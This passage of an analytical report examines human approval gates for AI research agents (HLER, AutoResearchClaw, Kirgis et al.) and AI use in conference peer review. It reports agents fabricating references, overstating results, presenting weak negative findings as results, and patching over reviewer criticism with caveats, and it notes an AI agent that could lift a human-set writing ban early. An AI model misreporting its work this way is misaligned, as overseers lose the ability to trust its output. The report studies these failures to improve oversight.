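Research projects take longer than the tasks in most laboratory experiments on AI advice, and they have no answer key. In 2026 several teams let AI agents carry out whole projects and then examined the results. Zhu, Wang and Zhang ran 280 social science projects, only some of which stopped at set points for a person's approval (*(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, 2026).

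### How HLER divides the work

The HLER (Human-in-the-Loop Economic Research) system gives each stage of a study to a separate agent. Some agents use an LLM, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to propose questions, criticise the research design and interpret the results. Others run fixed code that builds the dataset and calculates the estimates, so the same instructions always produce the same numbers.

A human principal investigator controls three decision gates. At the first, she picks one of the proposed questions. At the second, she approves the identification strategy, which is the argument for why a comparison in the data shows cause and effect. In the reading study, someone should have asked at this gate how the team knew the pupils wouldn't have improved anyway. At the third, she decides whether the paper is fit to publish.

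The investigator chooses the question before she sees any estimates and approves the strategy before she sees the final ones, so she can't choose either one to get an answer she likes. Zhu and colleagues compare this to pre-registration, in which researchers commit to a plan before they analyse the data. This commitment matters more when a paper takes 20 to 25 minutes to produce and costs about a dollar. In *HLER*, Zhu and Wang (2026) describe an earlier version with two approval gates and warn that someone who ran many questions and reported only the one with a significant result would be engaging in automated "p-hacking". HLER logs every question it proposes, but the researcher still has to disclose the log.

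### The main result

For comparison, Zhu and colleagues built an unconstrained version with the same LLM and the same prompts for the reasoning agents that both versions shared. The LLM also wrote the code for the data and the estimates, and nothing stopped for approval. Each version ran 25 times on each of four datasets, for a total of 200 runs. Three experts judged every run by majority verdict on three criteria: whether the data could answer the question, whether the identification strategy was credible, and whether the text matched the estimates and cited real sources.

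The unconstrained version had at least one critical failure in 72 per cent of runs, compared with 16 per cent for HLER. The table gives the failure rates by dataset and the number of results for each dataset's name in PubMed, an index of medical research. Zhu and colleagues used this number as a rough guide to how familiar the LLM might be with the data.

| Dataset | PubMed results | Unconstrained | HLER | Gap in points |
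|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Biobank | 18,601 | 64% | 12% | 52 |
| China Health and Nutrition Survey | 15,772 | 72% | 16% | 56 |
| China Health and Retirement Longitudinal Study | 5,175 | 64% | 20% | 44 |
| Population registers from Liaoning, about 1749–1909 | 2 | 88% | 16% | 72 |

Zhu and colleagues predicted that HLER would help most with unfamiliar data, and the gap is largest for the Liaoning registers. But among the other three datasets, the least familiar has the smallest gap, contrary to the prediction. Zhu and colleagues call the evidence suggestive, which seems right because a single run changes a rate by four points.

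Fabrications such as invented references were the main fault in 21 unconstrained runs and three HLER runs. Text that misreported or overstated the results was the main fault in 18 unconstrained runs and three HLER runs. Data-processing errors were the main fault in only one run of each version, which is surprising because HLER's fixed code is meant to prevent them. The raters recorded only the most serious fault in each failed run, so coding errors may have contributed to some of the other failures.

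### Failures and refusals

The raters found that 35 of the 100 HLER runs lacked a credible identification strategy, but only 16 runs counted as failures, because a run failed only if a paper that went forward had a critical defect. If the investigator refused to publish because she had found a flaw, Zhu and colleagues counted the run as a successful "containment". This rule makes sense for a university that cares about what it publishes, but the unconstrained version had no way to stop a paper from going forward, so all its flawed papers counted as failures.

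Zhu and colleagues don't report how many papers the investigators refused, but their other figures limit the possible number. If every approved paper that missed a criterion counted as a failure, the investigators must have stopped at least 19 of the 35. They therefore approved at most 81 papers, 16 of which had a critical defect, so at least about one in five approved papers was faulty. Counting refused studies too, at least 35 per cent of HLER runs were flawed, against 72 per cent without constraints. HLER therefore cut the share of flawed studies by about half at most, and refusals account for the rest of the drop.

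It is also unknown how many sound papers the investigators refused. An investigator who refused everything would have had a failure rate of zero, so the failure rate can't show whether the investigators had good judgment. Refusals can't explain the whole improvement, though, because HLER's runs also did better on each criterion separately. For example, the research question could be answered with the data in 83 per cent of HLER's runs, compared with 37 per cent of the unconstrained runs.

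One refused study examined how a rural health insurance scheme in China had affected inflammation, using city residents as the comparison group. This comparison works only if the two groups were changing in similar ways before the scheme began, and the fixed code showed that they were not. The LLM's early drafts understated the problem. Later reviews treated it as serious, and the investigator refused to publish. The warning had appeared at the identification stage, so a firm decision to stop at the second gate could have made the writing and reviews unnecessary.

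The same three experts rated all 280 runs without being told which version had produced each one. They agreed fairly well (an average kappa of 0.67, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). But some HLER records ended with a person's documented refusal, which the unconstrained version could not produce, so a rater who read one would have known which version it came from.

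Zhu and colleagues don't say who the gatekeepers were, how many there were, or whether any of them had helped build HLER. A gatekeeper who designed the system and knows the raters' criteria may check more carefully than a supervisor with a deadline. HLER also ran AI approval agents at its gates, and the unconstrained version did not, so some of the improvement may come from the extra AI review.

The experiment didn't measure attention, despite the paper's title. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge they don't know how long the investigators spent at each gate, what they looked at, or whether two investigators would have made the same decisions. So the results can't show how much automation bias affected the approvals, or how little time a university could allow for them.

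### Gates or fixed code

A further 80 runs tested the gates and the fixed code separately. They used two of the Chinese surveys, with 20 runs for each combination. The table shows how many failed.

| | With human gates | Without human gates |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed code | 4 of 20 (20%) | 7 of 20 (35%) |
| Code written by the LLM | 9 of 20 (45%) | 14 of 20 (70%) |

On average, the gates lowered the failure rate by 20 percentage points and the fixed code lowered it by 30. A rough calculation from these counts gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of −1 to 41 points for the gates and 9 to 51 for the fixed code. The evidence for the fixed code is therefore stronger, even though the scoring rule favoured the gates.

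Approval gates and fixed code seem to partly make up for each other's absence, since the gates prevented five failures when the LLM wrote the code and only three when the code was fixed. This reading fits the figures better than Zhu and colleagues' suggestion that the two features strengthen each other, which they base on the failure rate rising 50 points when both were removed but only 15 and 25 points when they were removed separately. There were too few runs to be sure of either reading, and Zhu and colleagues call theirs exploratory. A laboratory that can't spare anyone to staff three gates could still get much of the benefit from fixed code, which by itself halved the failure rate.

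Simple automatic checks also helped in the earlier version of HLER. Zhu and Wang found that, before anyone chose a question, 87 per cent of the LLM's questions were feasible when it first received an inventory and statistical summary of the data, compared with 41 per cent when it received only the dataset's name and a broad topic.

### How much effort a gate deserves

Zhu and colleagues also propose a formula for dividing a researcher's effort between a gate for one task and general oversight of the project:

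λ* = (1/ψA) · log(χ · n · ψA / ψZ)

- **λ\*** is the best share of effort to spend at the gate. The rest goes to general oversight.
- **n** is the number of candidate outputs the AI produces for the task, such as draft hypotheses.
- **χ** describes how the quality of the candidates varies. A high value means that they are all about equally good, and a low value means that a few are much better than the rest.
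- **ψA** is how productive effort is at the gate, and **ψZ** is how productive it is in general oversight.

The logarithm is the natural one. The formula comes from a trade-off. General oversight raises the quality of the work, but comparing and combining the candidates creates a "coordination burden" that lowers it, and only effort at the gate reduces this burden. If λ is the share spent at the gate, the part of log quality that depends on it is:

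ψZ · (1 − λ) − χ · n · e^(−ψA·λ)

Moving effort to the gate lowers the first term at a rate of ψZ and raises the second at a rate of χ·n·ψA·e^(−ψA·λ). The best share of effort is the λ at which these rates are equal, and solving for it gives the formula.

If χ = 1, ψA = 2, ψZ = 1 and n = 2, the best share of the researcher's effort to spend at the gate is half the natural logarithm of 4, or about 69 per cent. The result is then 0.82 times the quality of the AI's output before either effect, compared with 0.76 times if she spent all her effort at the gate and 0.37 times if she spent none there.

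The best share is zero whenever χ·n·ψA is no larger than ψZ, which happens in the example if ψA falls to 0.5. An investigator who signs everything has a ψA close to zero, so on this model she should leave the gate and do something else. With four candidates instead of two, the formula gives 1.04, but she can't spend more than all her effort, so the best share is 1.

Most of this depends on the assumed burden. If general oversight also reduced that burden, the case for gates would be weaker. Zhu and colleagues also assume that a gatekeeper is as effective on her thirtieth approval as on her first. The LLM's familiarity with the data cancels out of the formula, so the recommended share is the same for the Liaoning registers as for UK Biobank, other things being equal. The prediction that gates help more with unfamiliar data comes from a separate assumption about how close the runs are to the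 threshold for failure. Zhu and colleagues didn't estimate any of the four quantities or vary the gatekeepers' effort, so 0.69 only illustrates how the formula works.

### Where to put the gates

HLER's gates were in fixed places, so it can't show whether other places would be better. In *AutoResearchClaw*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) varied when guidance arrived. Their system takes a machine-learning project through 23 stages, from an idea to a paper. They ran it once on each of ten topics in each of seven modes and scored the papers from 1 to 10, counting 5 or more as acceptable.

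| Mode | When guidance arrives | Valid runs | Average score | Acceptable papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-Auto | Never | 8 | 4.03 | 2 |
| Gate-Only | Choice of literature, experiment design, final quality check | 10 | 5.03 | 5 |
| CoPilot | The same three, plus hypotheses, analysis of results and draft | 8 | 7.27 | 7 |
| Thorough | At the end of each of eight phases | 7 | 4.86 | 3 |
| Step-by-Step | At all 23 stages | 10 | 5.19 | 5 |
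| Pre-Experiment | Literature, hypotheses, design | 8 | 4.28 | 3 |
| Post-Experiment | Analysis, draft, final quality check | 6 | 5.08 | 3 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that a few well-placed interventions work better than either full automation or constant approval. They report acceptance rates of 87.5 per cent for CoPilot and 50 per cent for Step-by-Step, but these rates exclude runs that produced no valid paper. Across all ten topics, CoPilot produced seven acceptable papers and Step-by-Step produced five. The number of interventions is uncertain, because the results table lists six for CoPilot and 23 for Step-by-Step, while the text gives 19 and 29.

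The guidance came from scripts rather than live people, so fatigue can't explain why Step-by-Step did worse than CoPilot. Liu and colleagues say that approvals at unimportant stages "add noise without information". But each mode received the same guidance at the stages it covered, so Step-by-Step should have had all of CoPilot's advice plus some harmless approvals. With one run per topic, chance may explain part of the gap. In a separate test, the system ran unattended three times on each topic and kept the best paper. This raised the Full-Auto average to 5.62, above every mode except CoPilot, though only three of the ten papers were acceptable. More computing may therefore provide some of the benefit of human guidance.

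The experiment is more useful for showing what early and late guidance can each do. On one topic, early guidance cut an experiment from 240 combinations of conditions to a feasible 60, but nobody then checked whether the paper's claims matched its results. Late guidance corrected the claims but couldn't supply missing evidence, so four of the ten Post-Experiment runs produced no valid paper.

One topic compared ways of testing a statistical model on a small sample. With no guidance, all eight methods produced identical results of zero. An automatic check flagged this, but the system carried on and wrote the paper. The paper also passed a check for invented numbers, because the zeros were real measurements. In CoPilot mode, the guidance included an instruction to verify that the methods gave different results, and the finished paper scored 8 instead of 4. This instruction went beyond approving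 or rejecting work at a gate, and a supervisor could give it only if she understood the experiment.

AutoResearchClaw can also determine automatically when to pause. It pauses for help when its uncertainty is high, and stops pausing at stages where the researcher nearly always approves. This saves time if she approves because the work is good, but if she has stopped reading it, her careless approvals will cause the system to remove the human check.

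### When an AI agent can open the gate

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents that worked with almost no human direction. They took the main questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One paper was about the personas that LLMs adopt, and the other was about detecting when the data given to a certain kind of model has changed. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model use and access to powerful processors. Researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would a conference submission.

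The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, fixed faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. People intervened only to repair a software bug, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. But the original authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. The agents had started with ideas much like the authors' own, then dropped the most ambitious ones within ten hours because of small tests on hand-picked or synthetic data. They presented the weak negative results as findings. Both agents left more than half of their model-use budget unspent.

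Kirgis and colleagues had tried to prevent this by barring the agents from writing during the first 48 hours. But they let another AI agent lift the ban early if it judged that the agents had explored enough. In the persona project, the agent settled on an approach after about five hours.

The AI reviewers noticed many of the faults that the human experts later raised, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of redesigning the research. Like the AI critic that Zheng and colleagues describe, their reviewer had no power to stop the work.

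The sample was only two papers, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them and may have preferred their own way of answering the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, and saw nearly all the same failures. They had no comparison group with a human gatekeeper, so they can't show that one would have rescued either paper. Still, the agents went wrong at much the same point as in the insurance study and the experiment with eight identical results. This was after an early test had shown a problem and before the system settled on a design. A person with the power to send the work back would probably be most useful at that point.

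### Whether stronger models will still need gates

Gates will probably matter less as models improve. HLER's results come from Claude Sonnet 4.6, and fabrication was the most common main fault in its unconstrained runs. Kirgis and colleagues used a more capable model and found no sign that it had hidden or misrepresented data. Under the rule for when review is worthwhile, a gate is less useful when errors are rarer. In the HLER formula, better general oversight also raises ψZ, which lowers the share of effort that should go to a gate. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5, and their two rejections may not predict how those models perform.

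The case that gates will matter as much, or more, starts from the kind of error that remains. Identification was the hardest criterion for HLER even with its gates, often because the data couldn't support the causal claim. A better model can't create a missing comparison group, though it may be quicker to admit that there isn't one. Agents are also doing more between one human decision and the next. *Atria Dawn* (2026), a report by the developers of an AI model of that name, analyses 769 records of their own tasks. People made the final choice in 85.5 per cent of decisions about methods and parameters, and human help resolved 76 per cent of the difficulties. But over four weeks, the median number of agent actions for each human prompt rose from 11 to 28.5. The people still had authority, but each decision rested on more work than before, so the verification debt could grow even if the model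 made fewer mistakes. (The records come from one project and rely partly on participants' memories, and they don't show whether the human choices were better than the agents' would have been.)

How long human approval stays useful probably depends on the stage of the research. Fixed code can already check references and compare the numbers in a text with the results, so a person adds little to those checks. People should remain useful for longer in choosing the question and approving the research design, because these tasks need the kind of judgment that the agents lacked. A person will still need to approve publication, whatever the error rate, so that someone is accountable for it.

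Nobody has yet published a repeat of the HLER experiment with a stronger model. Model use for all 280 runs would have cost at most about $420, so the main expense of a repeat would be the experts' time. A repeat could also measure how long the gatekeepers take and plant flawed designs among the sound ones.

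## Field evidence from peer review

Peer review affects researchers' careers, whereas the AI-written papers in these experiments had little effect on anyone's. It is also the largest-scale case researchers have observed of people and AI sharing work on an academic decision. Most of the evidence comes from machine-learning conferences, whose organisers must judge tens of thousands of papers and are willing to experiment with their own procedures.

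### Who decides on a paper

Reviewers advise on whether to publish a paper, but they don't make the decision. At a journal, the editor does. In computer science, the big conferences publish full papers, and many researchers value them as highly as journals. At these conferences, several reviewers score each paper and write reports on it. An area chair weighs the reports, leads the discussion and recommends acceptance or rejection, and more senior chairs make the final decision. The area chair can disregard a poor report, but only if she notices that it is poor.

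The number of submissions makes peer review harder. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) received more than 30,000 submissions for its 2026 conference, about twice as many as the year before, and needed over 28,000 people to judge them.

### An AI review for every paper

AAAI responded with a pilot. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026), who built the AI system, describe and evaluate the pilot in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*. All 22,977 papers that reached full review received one AI review, labelled as such, and at least two human reviews. Senior committee members and area chairs could use all the reviews when choosing which papers advanced to a second phase. Authors whose papers advanced could then reply to both the AI and human reviews.

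AAAI barred the system from replacing any human reviewer, giving a paper a score, or accepting or rejecting it. The ban on scores looks wise. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues (2026) had three LLMs review 50 papers from the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). Human reviewers gave these papers an average score of 4.3. GPT-5, the model AAAI used, gave them 6.8, and the other two gave them 7.9. GPT-5's ranking of the papers partly matched the human reviewers' ranking (a correlation of 0.62), but the other models' scores hardly differed between accepted and rejected papers.

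The AAAI system worked in four stages:

1. **Preparation.** Software converted each PDF into text with the equations and tables marked up, because the model had misread them in early tests. The model then worked from both versions.
2. **Five separate checks.** The model examined the paper's story (whether the evidence supports the claimed contribution), presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. It could run code to check evaluations and correctness, and search the web for related work to judge significance.
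3. **Drafting.** The model combined its findings into a review, criticised that review against the paper, and revised it.
4. **Screening.** A second model looked for offensive language, possible bias, missing parts and clues to the authors' identities. People inspected every review that it flagged.

The whole run took less than a day and cost under a dollar per paper. OpenAI covered the cost with donated credits. According to AAAI's *FAQ for the AI Assisted Peer Review Process Pilot Program* (2025), the team had first tried the system on papers with deliberate mathematical errors and on papers with text meant to manipulate it.

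AAAI had announced that human experts would review all the AI-generated content. Biswas and colleagues describe narrower checks before release. They inspected the output of the five checks for a first batch of 30 per cent of papers, and later inspected the flagged reviews. The screening model was not given the papers, so it could not check whether a criticism was true. That judgement fell mostly to the reviewers, area chairs and authors who read the reviews afterwards. The team did check the references in 100 reviews and found one error in 1,356 citations, a real paper listed with the wrong venue.

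Biswas and colleagues tested how well the system detects weaknesses by having an LLM plant 783 of them in copies of 120 papers from the previous year's conference. Another LLM judged whether each review had identified the planted weakness. The table compares the full system with a single prompt asking the model for a review.

| Where the weakness was | Number | Caught with a single prompt | Caught by the full system |
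|---|---|---|---|
| Story | 153 | 35% | 67% |
| Presentation | 173 | 42% | 57% |
| Evaluations | 159 | 52% | 75% |
| Correctness | 144 | 61% | 76% |
| Significance | 154 | 26% | 45% |
| All | 783 | 43% | 64% |

This puts the catch rate d, in the rule for when review is worthwhile, at 0.64, at least for planted weaknesses. It gives no value for f, because the benchmark did not count how often the system criticised something sound. Human reviewers did not take the same test, but *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier conference experiment in which only one of 79 human reviews noticed a planted flaw. The flaws were different, so the two rates aren't comparable, but 64 per cent may be high by human standards.

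The system also left some of its own findings out of the final reviews. The check for significance caught 53 per cent of the weaknesses in significance, but only 45 per cent made it into the final reviews.

### What readers thought of the AI reviews

AAAI attached a questionnaire to every human and AI review. Authors and committee members rated their agreement with statements on a scale from −2 to 2 and submitted 5,834 responses. They rated AI reviews better than human ones on six of nine criteria, with the largest differences in identifying technical errors (0.67 points), raising points the reader had not considered (0.61) and suggesting better presentation (0.54). But they also thought that the AI reviews overemphasised minor issues more (by 0.38 points), contained more technical errors (0.22) and gave more wrong or unhelpful suggestions (0.11).

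Overall, 54 per cent of respondents found the AI reviews useful and 20 per cent did not. Among committee members, 47 per cent agreed that the AI had found problems a human reviewer would have struggled to catch, and 49 per cent agreed that it had missed points a human would probably have caught.

The most common complaint in the 320 written comments was that the AI judged novelty and importance badly, which fits its low score for significance on the benchmark. Readers also complained of nitpicking, excessive length, misreadings, and a shallow grasp of the paper's field. Some worried that authors would write to please the AI, or that people would lose their reviewing skills.

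These ratings don't show that AAAI made better decisions. Every paper received an AI review, so there was no comparison group, and nobody independently checked whether the right papers were accepted. Only 14 per cent of the committee members who answered said that the AI review had changed their evaluation of the paper, while 56 per cent said it had not. Those changes could have made the evaluations better or worse. For example, an area chair might mistakenly reject an original paper because the AI review devoted two pages to a real but repairable gap in a proof, even if everyone involved rated that review as thorough and accurate.

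The ratings are also a doubtful measure of review quality. People chose whether to respond, and only about 2,000 responses concerned AI reviews. Committee members supplied 71 per cent of those, while authors supplied 65 per cent of the ratings of human reviews. If authors judge any review of their own work more harshly, part of the overall gap comes from who did the rating. Comparing ratings within each group avoids this problem, and it shows that committee members preferred AI reviews less strongly than authors did.

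Length can mislead raters too. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment at NeurIPS in which evaluators gave higher marks to reviews that the experimenters had lengthened without adding anything useful. In a comparison by Fichtl and colleagues, GPT-5's reviews averaged 3,447 words and the human ones 454. GPT-5 raised 52 per cent of the weaknesses that the human reviewers had together listed, while a single human reviewer raised 27 per cent of those the others had listed. When they compared equal numbers of criticisms, GPT-5 did about as well as one human reviewer.

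Knowing that AI may be involved also affects ratings. Livaudais and Iourovitski presented *AI-Augmented Peer Review, Collaboration Dynamics, and Human Reviewer Performance* at the Peer Review Congress, a meeting for research on scientific publishing. For 100 manuscripts, they compared reviews from people, from three AI tools, and from people working with each tool. Other researchers rated the reviews from 0 to 5.

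| AI tool | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Symby | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| GPT-4 | 3.1 | 3.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 3 | 3.4 | 3.5 |

People alone scored 3.3, so each combination beat both the person and the tool. This is better than Vaccaro and colleagues' average for people working with AI, perhaps because writing a review is an open-ended task. But both researchers work for the company that makes Symby, the tool that came first. Raters who knew that AI might be involved also gave lower scores, averaging 3.0 against 3.7 from the others. That gap is nearly as large as the one between the best combination and people alone. Every AI review at AAAI was labeled, so if the same thing happened there, readers may have rated those reviews lower than they would have without the label.

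### AI as a coach

At ICLR 2025, the AI commented on the reviewers' reports instead of writing its own. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025, *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*) randomly selected half of the conference's 44,831 reports for feedback. About an hour after submitting a selected report, the reviewer usually received three or four comments pointing out vague criticisms, questions the paper had already answered, and unprofessional remarks. Only the reviewer and the programme chairs could see the comments, and the reviewer was free to ignore them.

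One reviewer asked how a method performed on Llama, a family of LLMs. The AI pointed out that the paper already contained results for one Llama model, and the reviewer changed the question to ask about a newer one. The system was not meant to suggest new criticisms, and one of its steps removed inaccurate or petty comments.

Feedback raised the share of reviewers who revised their reports to 26.6 per cent, from 9.4 per cent in the control group. Two researchers who did not know which version came first preferred the revised one in 89 of 100 pairs. But those pairs came from reviewers who had used more than 60 per cent of their feedback, so the result shows only how coaching helps reviewers who take it seriously. Across all the selected reviews, feedback added an average of 14 words.

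Authors wrote 6 per cent longer replies to reviewers in the feedback group. Papers with at least one review selected for feedback were accepted 32.3 per cent of the time, against 30.8 per cent for papers with none, a difference that could be due to chance. The feedback was not meant to change the acceptance rate, and clearer criticism can help an author whether or not the paper is accepted. The study is good evidence that AI feedback makes some reviews more specific, but it doesn't show that the conference chose better papers.

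### Two policies at one conference

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) banned reviewers from using LLMs in 2025. Before the 2026 conference, its organisers surveyed past reviewers and found them divided. In the survey that offered a complete ban, which only 74 people answered, about 40 per cent strongly preferred the ban and about 30 per cent strongly preferred to allow some use. The organisers chose to have both, as Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews*, explain:

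- **Conservative policy.** Reviewers may not use LLMs at any stage.
- **Permissive policy.** Reviewers may use an LLM to understand the paper and related work, and to polish what they have written. They may give it the paper if the service protects confidentiality. They may not ask it for strengths and weaknesses, points to raise, an outline or a draft.

Authors could insist on the conservative policy, which banned reviewers from using AI, and did so for 29 per cent of papers in the main track. Among reviewers, 16 per cent preferred the conservative policy, 34 per cent preferred the permissive one, and half would accept either. The organisers matched papers with compatible reviewers and gave reviewers one policy for all the papers they reviewed. Nobody who strongly preferred the permissive policy had to work under the ban, but authors who insisted on the ban for their own papers had to be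 willing to review without AI. The arrangement gave authors, who suffer most from a bad review, some say over how reviewers worked.

### Enforcement and its objectors

To enforce the ban, the organisers gave each paper a mark that human readers would not see. If a reviewer gave the file to an LLM and copied its answer, the review would usually contain a recognisable trace. A person checked every flagged review before the organisers imposed any sanction. The organisers estimated the chance of even one false accusation at 1 in 10,000.

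They flagged 795 reviews by 506 reviewers, as Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, report. The organisers deleted these reviews. They also removed 51 reviewers from the pool for using an LLM in more than half of their reviews. The harshest penalty came from a rule that every submission must nominate one of its authors as a "reciprocal reviewer". The organisers rejected 497 papers tied to 398 reciprocal reviewers whom they had caught. (An early version of the post by Agarwal and colleagues gave the number of reciprocal reviewers as 506, but 108 of those flagged did not have that role for an active submission.)

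The obvious objection is that the penalty also falls on co-authors. A doctoral student who needs the publication might have her paper rejected because a co-author broke the rule while reviewing somebody else's work, even though she could not have supervised that reviewing. This comes close to the failure that Gaube and colleagues warn about, in which people are held responsible for harm they cannot prevent. The rejections were also unrelated to the papers' merits, and the organisers said they were not judging the quality of the flagged reviews either.

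In the organisers' defence, the reviewers had explicitly agreed not to use LLMs, and ICML had warned that it might reject all the papers of a reviewer who failed in her duties. It is also hard to design a penalty that affects only the reviewer, because barring an overworked reviewer from reviewing would hardly punish her. Barring her from submitting papers the next year would be fairer, because future collaborators could take the ban into account before starting work with her.

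Another objection is that strict enforcement may lead reviewers to opt out of the ban. In Nature's *Major conference catches illicit AI use*, one researcher predicts that the penalty will "only demotivate all the reviewers" and that they will choose options that allow AI.

For its 2026 conference, ICLR allowed reviewers to use LLMs if they disclosed it, but prohibited posting false claims or invented references, whoever had written them. The organisers used AI-text detectors only to select reviews for closer inspection, and an area chair had to find concrete evidence before anyone was punished. This is safer than relying on a detector alone, which has led to false accusations against students. But the penalties could include rejecting the reviewer's own papers, which put innocent co-authors at risk.

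### How many reviewers use AI

ICML caught only a small share of the reviewers who broke its rules on LLM use. In an anonymous survey by Kim and colleagues after the conference, 22.5 per cent of respondents under the conservative policy said they had used an LLM anyway. The 506 flagged reviewers, whom the survey excluded, made up less than 5 per cent of everyone under that policy. Under the permissive policy, 36.5 per cent of respondents admitted at least one forbidden use. For example, 16 per cent had used an LLM to draft an outline or part of a review, and 15 per cent to identify strengths or weaknesses.

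Reviewers often blamed their workload or said they were unsure where the limit was. The permissive policy did have gaps. For example, it did not explicitly cover using an LLM to check a paper for technical errors, which 41 per cent of reviewers under that policy had done. This can amount to having the LLM judge the paper, depending on whether the reviewer verifies its answer.

Area chairs had no specific guidance, though they are closer to the decision than reviewers are. Of the 160 who responded, 47 per cent had used an LLM for their duties. Nearly half of those who described their use had asked it to draw together the views of different reviewers. An AI summary that leaves out one reviewer's main objection could affect the outcome more than an AI-polished paragraph in a single report.

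Only 1,486 people answered the survey, and reviewers who had won ICML's top award were overrepresented. Other estimates vary, partly because they measure different things. Fichtl and colleagues cite a 2025 survey by the publisher Frontiers, in which 53 per cent of reviewers said they used AI, and an analysis of text from major conferences, which estimated that 6.5 to 16.9 per cent of it showed signs of LLM use. Both figures can be right, since a reviewer who asks an LLM to explain a theorem may leave no trace of this in her report.

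Among ICML reviewers who had used an LLM, 76 per cent said it had improved their reviews, though ICML's own experiment gives some reason to doubt that it did. Eighty-four per cent said they had read and verified its output very or extremely carefully, but the pilots who remembered confirming information that had never existed are a reason to doubt that the reviewers were so careful.

### What the ban changed

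ICML's organisers and outside researchers built a randomised experiment into the matching. They took the papers whose authors would accept either policy and switched a random 10 per cent to the conservative one. The conference accepted 27.0 per cent of the 1,686 switched papers and 26.5 per cent of the other 15,191. Their average scores were 3.31 and 3.32 out of 6. Reviews under the permissive policy were about 7 per cent longer, and area chairs rated them 0.08 points higher on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5. That small rating gap halved when Kim and colleagues adjusted for length.

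Reviewers who were willing to work under either policy were randomly assigned to one. On 940 papers that had reviews from both groups, the average difference in scores was 0.002 points, and area chairs saw no difference in quality.

This experiment compared two rules rather than AI with no AI, so it matters how much the rules changed what reviewers did. A detector classed 48 per cent of the sampled reviews from reviewers randomly assigned to the ban as human-written, and 35 per cent of those from reviewers assigned to the permissive policy. If the ban changed only 13 reviews in 100, an effect of about half a point on the scores in those reviews could be hidden in the margin of error. The survey suggests that the ban changed far more, since 91.5 per cent of reviewers under the permissive policy reported using an LLM, against 22.5 per cent under the ban. On those figures, the experiment would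 probably have detected an effect of more than about a tenth of a point. (Both are rough calculations, and the survey's respondents were not a random sample.)

The two policies had equal acceptance rates but may have selected different papers, or papers of different quality, because a policy can improve some decisions and worsen others without changing the average. Peer review is inconsistent even without AI. Thakkar and colleagues cite a 2014 experiment at NeurIPS in which two independent committees disagreed about roughly a quarter of the papers. Still, the result counts against strong claims on either side, since allowing limited use of LLMs did not visibly inflate scores or produce reviews that area chairs found much better.

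### Rules at other conferences and journals

Fichtl and colleagues collected the rules for reviewers at 63 conferences on AI and language technology and 48 leading medical journals in May 2026.

| Rule for reviewers | Conferences | Medical journals |
|---|---|---|
| AI banned | 13 | 28 |
| Some uses allowed | 32 | 18 |
| The venue runs its own AI reviewing | 1 | 1 |
| No policy found | 17 | 1 |

The conference in the third row is AAAI. Conferences that allow some AI use mostly permit help with language. Medical journals that allow some use are more concerned with confidentiality, and 15 of the 18 forbid reviewers to upload the manuscript. Some research funders also ban AI in the review of grant applications. A professor who reviews for a journal, a conference and a funder in the same month may have to follow three different rules, none of which her university wrote.

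Rules that let reviewers use an LLM only for polishing are especially hard to enforce. Kim and colleagues cite a test of five detectors, which often classified human-written reviews as machine-written when an LLM had only polished them. An organiser who relied on such a tool would accuse reviewers who had followed the rules.

### Extra reviewer, coach or ban

| Arrangement | Who forms the criticisms | What it achieved | Effect on decisions |
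|---|---|---|---|
| AI as an extra reviewer (AAAI-26) | The AI, beside human reviewers who form their own | More readers found the reviews useful than not | Unknown, because every paper had one |
| AI as a coach (ICLR 2025) | The reviewer, who may revise after the AI comments | About 17 more reviewers in 100 revised their reports | No significant change in acceptance rate |
| AI banned (ICML 2026, conservative policy) | The reviewer alone, if she complies | Less use of AI, though many reviewers still used it | No detectable difference from limited use |

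Using AI to coach reviewers has the best supporting evidence and the least risk. The reviewer has already committed to a view before she sees the AI's comments, and she is the person best placed to judge them. But the coach was built to sharpen existing criticisms, so it would do little for a paper if all its reviewers had missed the fatal error.

An extra AI reviewer could catch that error, as it often did on the benchmark, but its long review would give area chairs more to read. A conference would do well to hide the AI review until the human reviews are in, and to limit it to technical checks because readers thought it judged novelty badly.

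ICML's results make it hard to justify a ban on LLMs in peer review as a way to improve decisions. Consent and confidentiality are better reasons for a ban, because some authors don't want their unpublished work given to an LLM. ICML respected that wish through its matching, without imposing a ban on everyone, but many reviewers broke their promise to those authors. Assigning fewer papers to each reviewer might improve compliance more than heavier penalties would, since reviewers often gave workload as their reason.

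According to Kim and colleagues, NeurIPS 2026 is also running a trial that randomly assigns volunteers to review without an LLM, with one they can use freely, or with one that guides them through set steps. To find out whether AI improves decisions, though, a conference would have to give AI reviews to a random half of its papers and later have independent experts look for serious errors in the accepted papers. It could also follow the rejected papers, which is easier than following rejected university applicants because authors often publish rejected papers elsewhere.

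## Case reports: admissions, marking and misconduct findings

An applicant whose essay got too low a score, or a student falsely accused of cheating, has fewer ways to recover than an author with a rejected conference paper. Most of what outsiders know about AI in these decisions comes from university announcements, internal notices and journalism. These accounts can show where oversight failed and how that harmed a particular person, but not how often such failures happen.

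### An AI as the second reader

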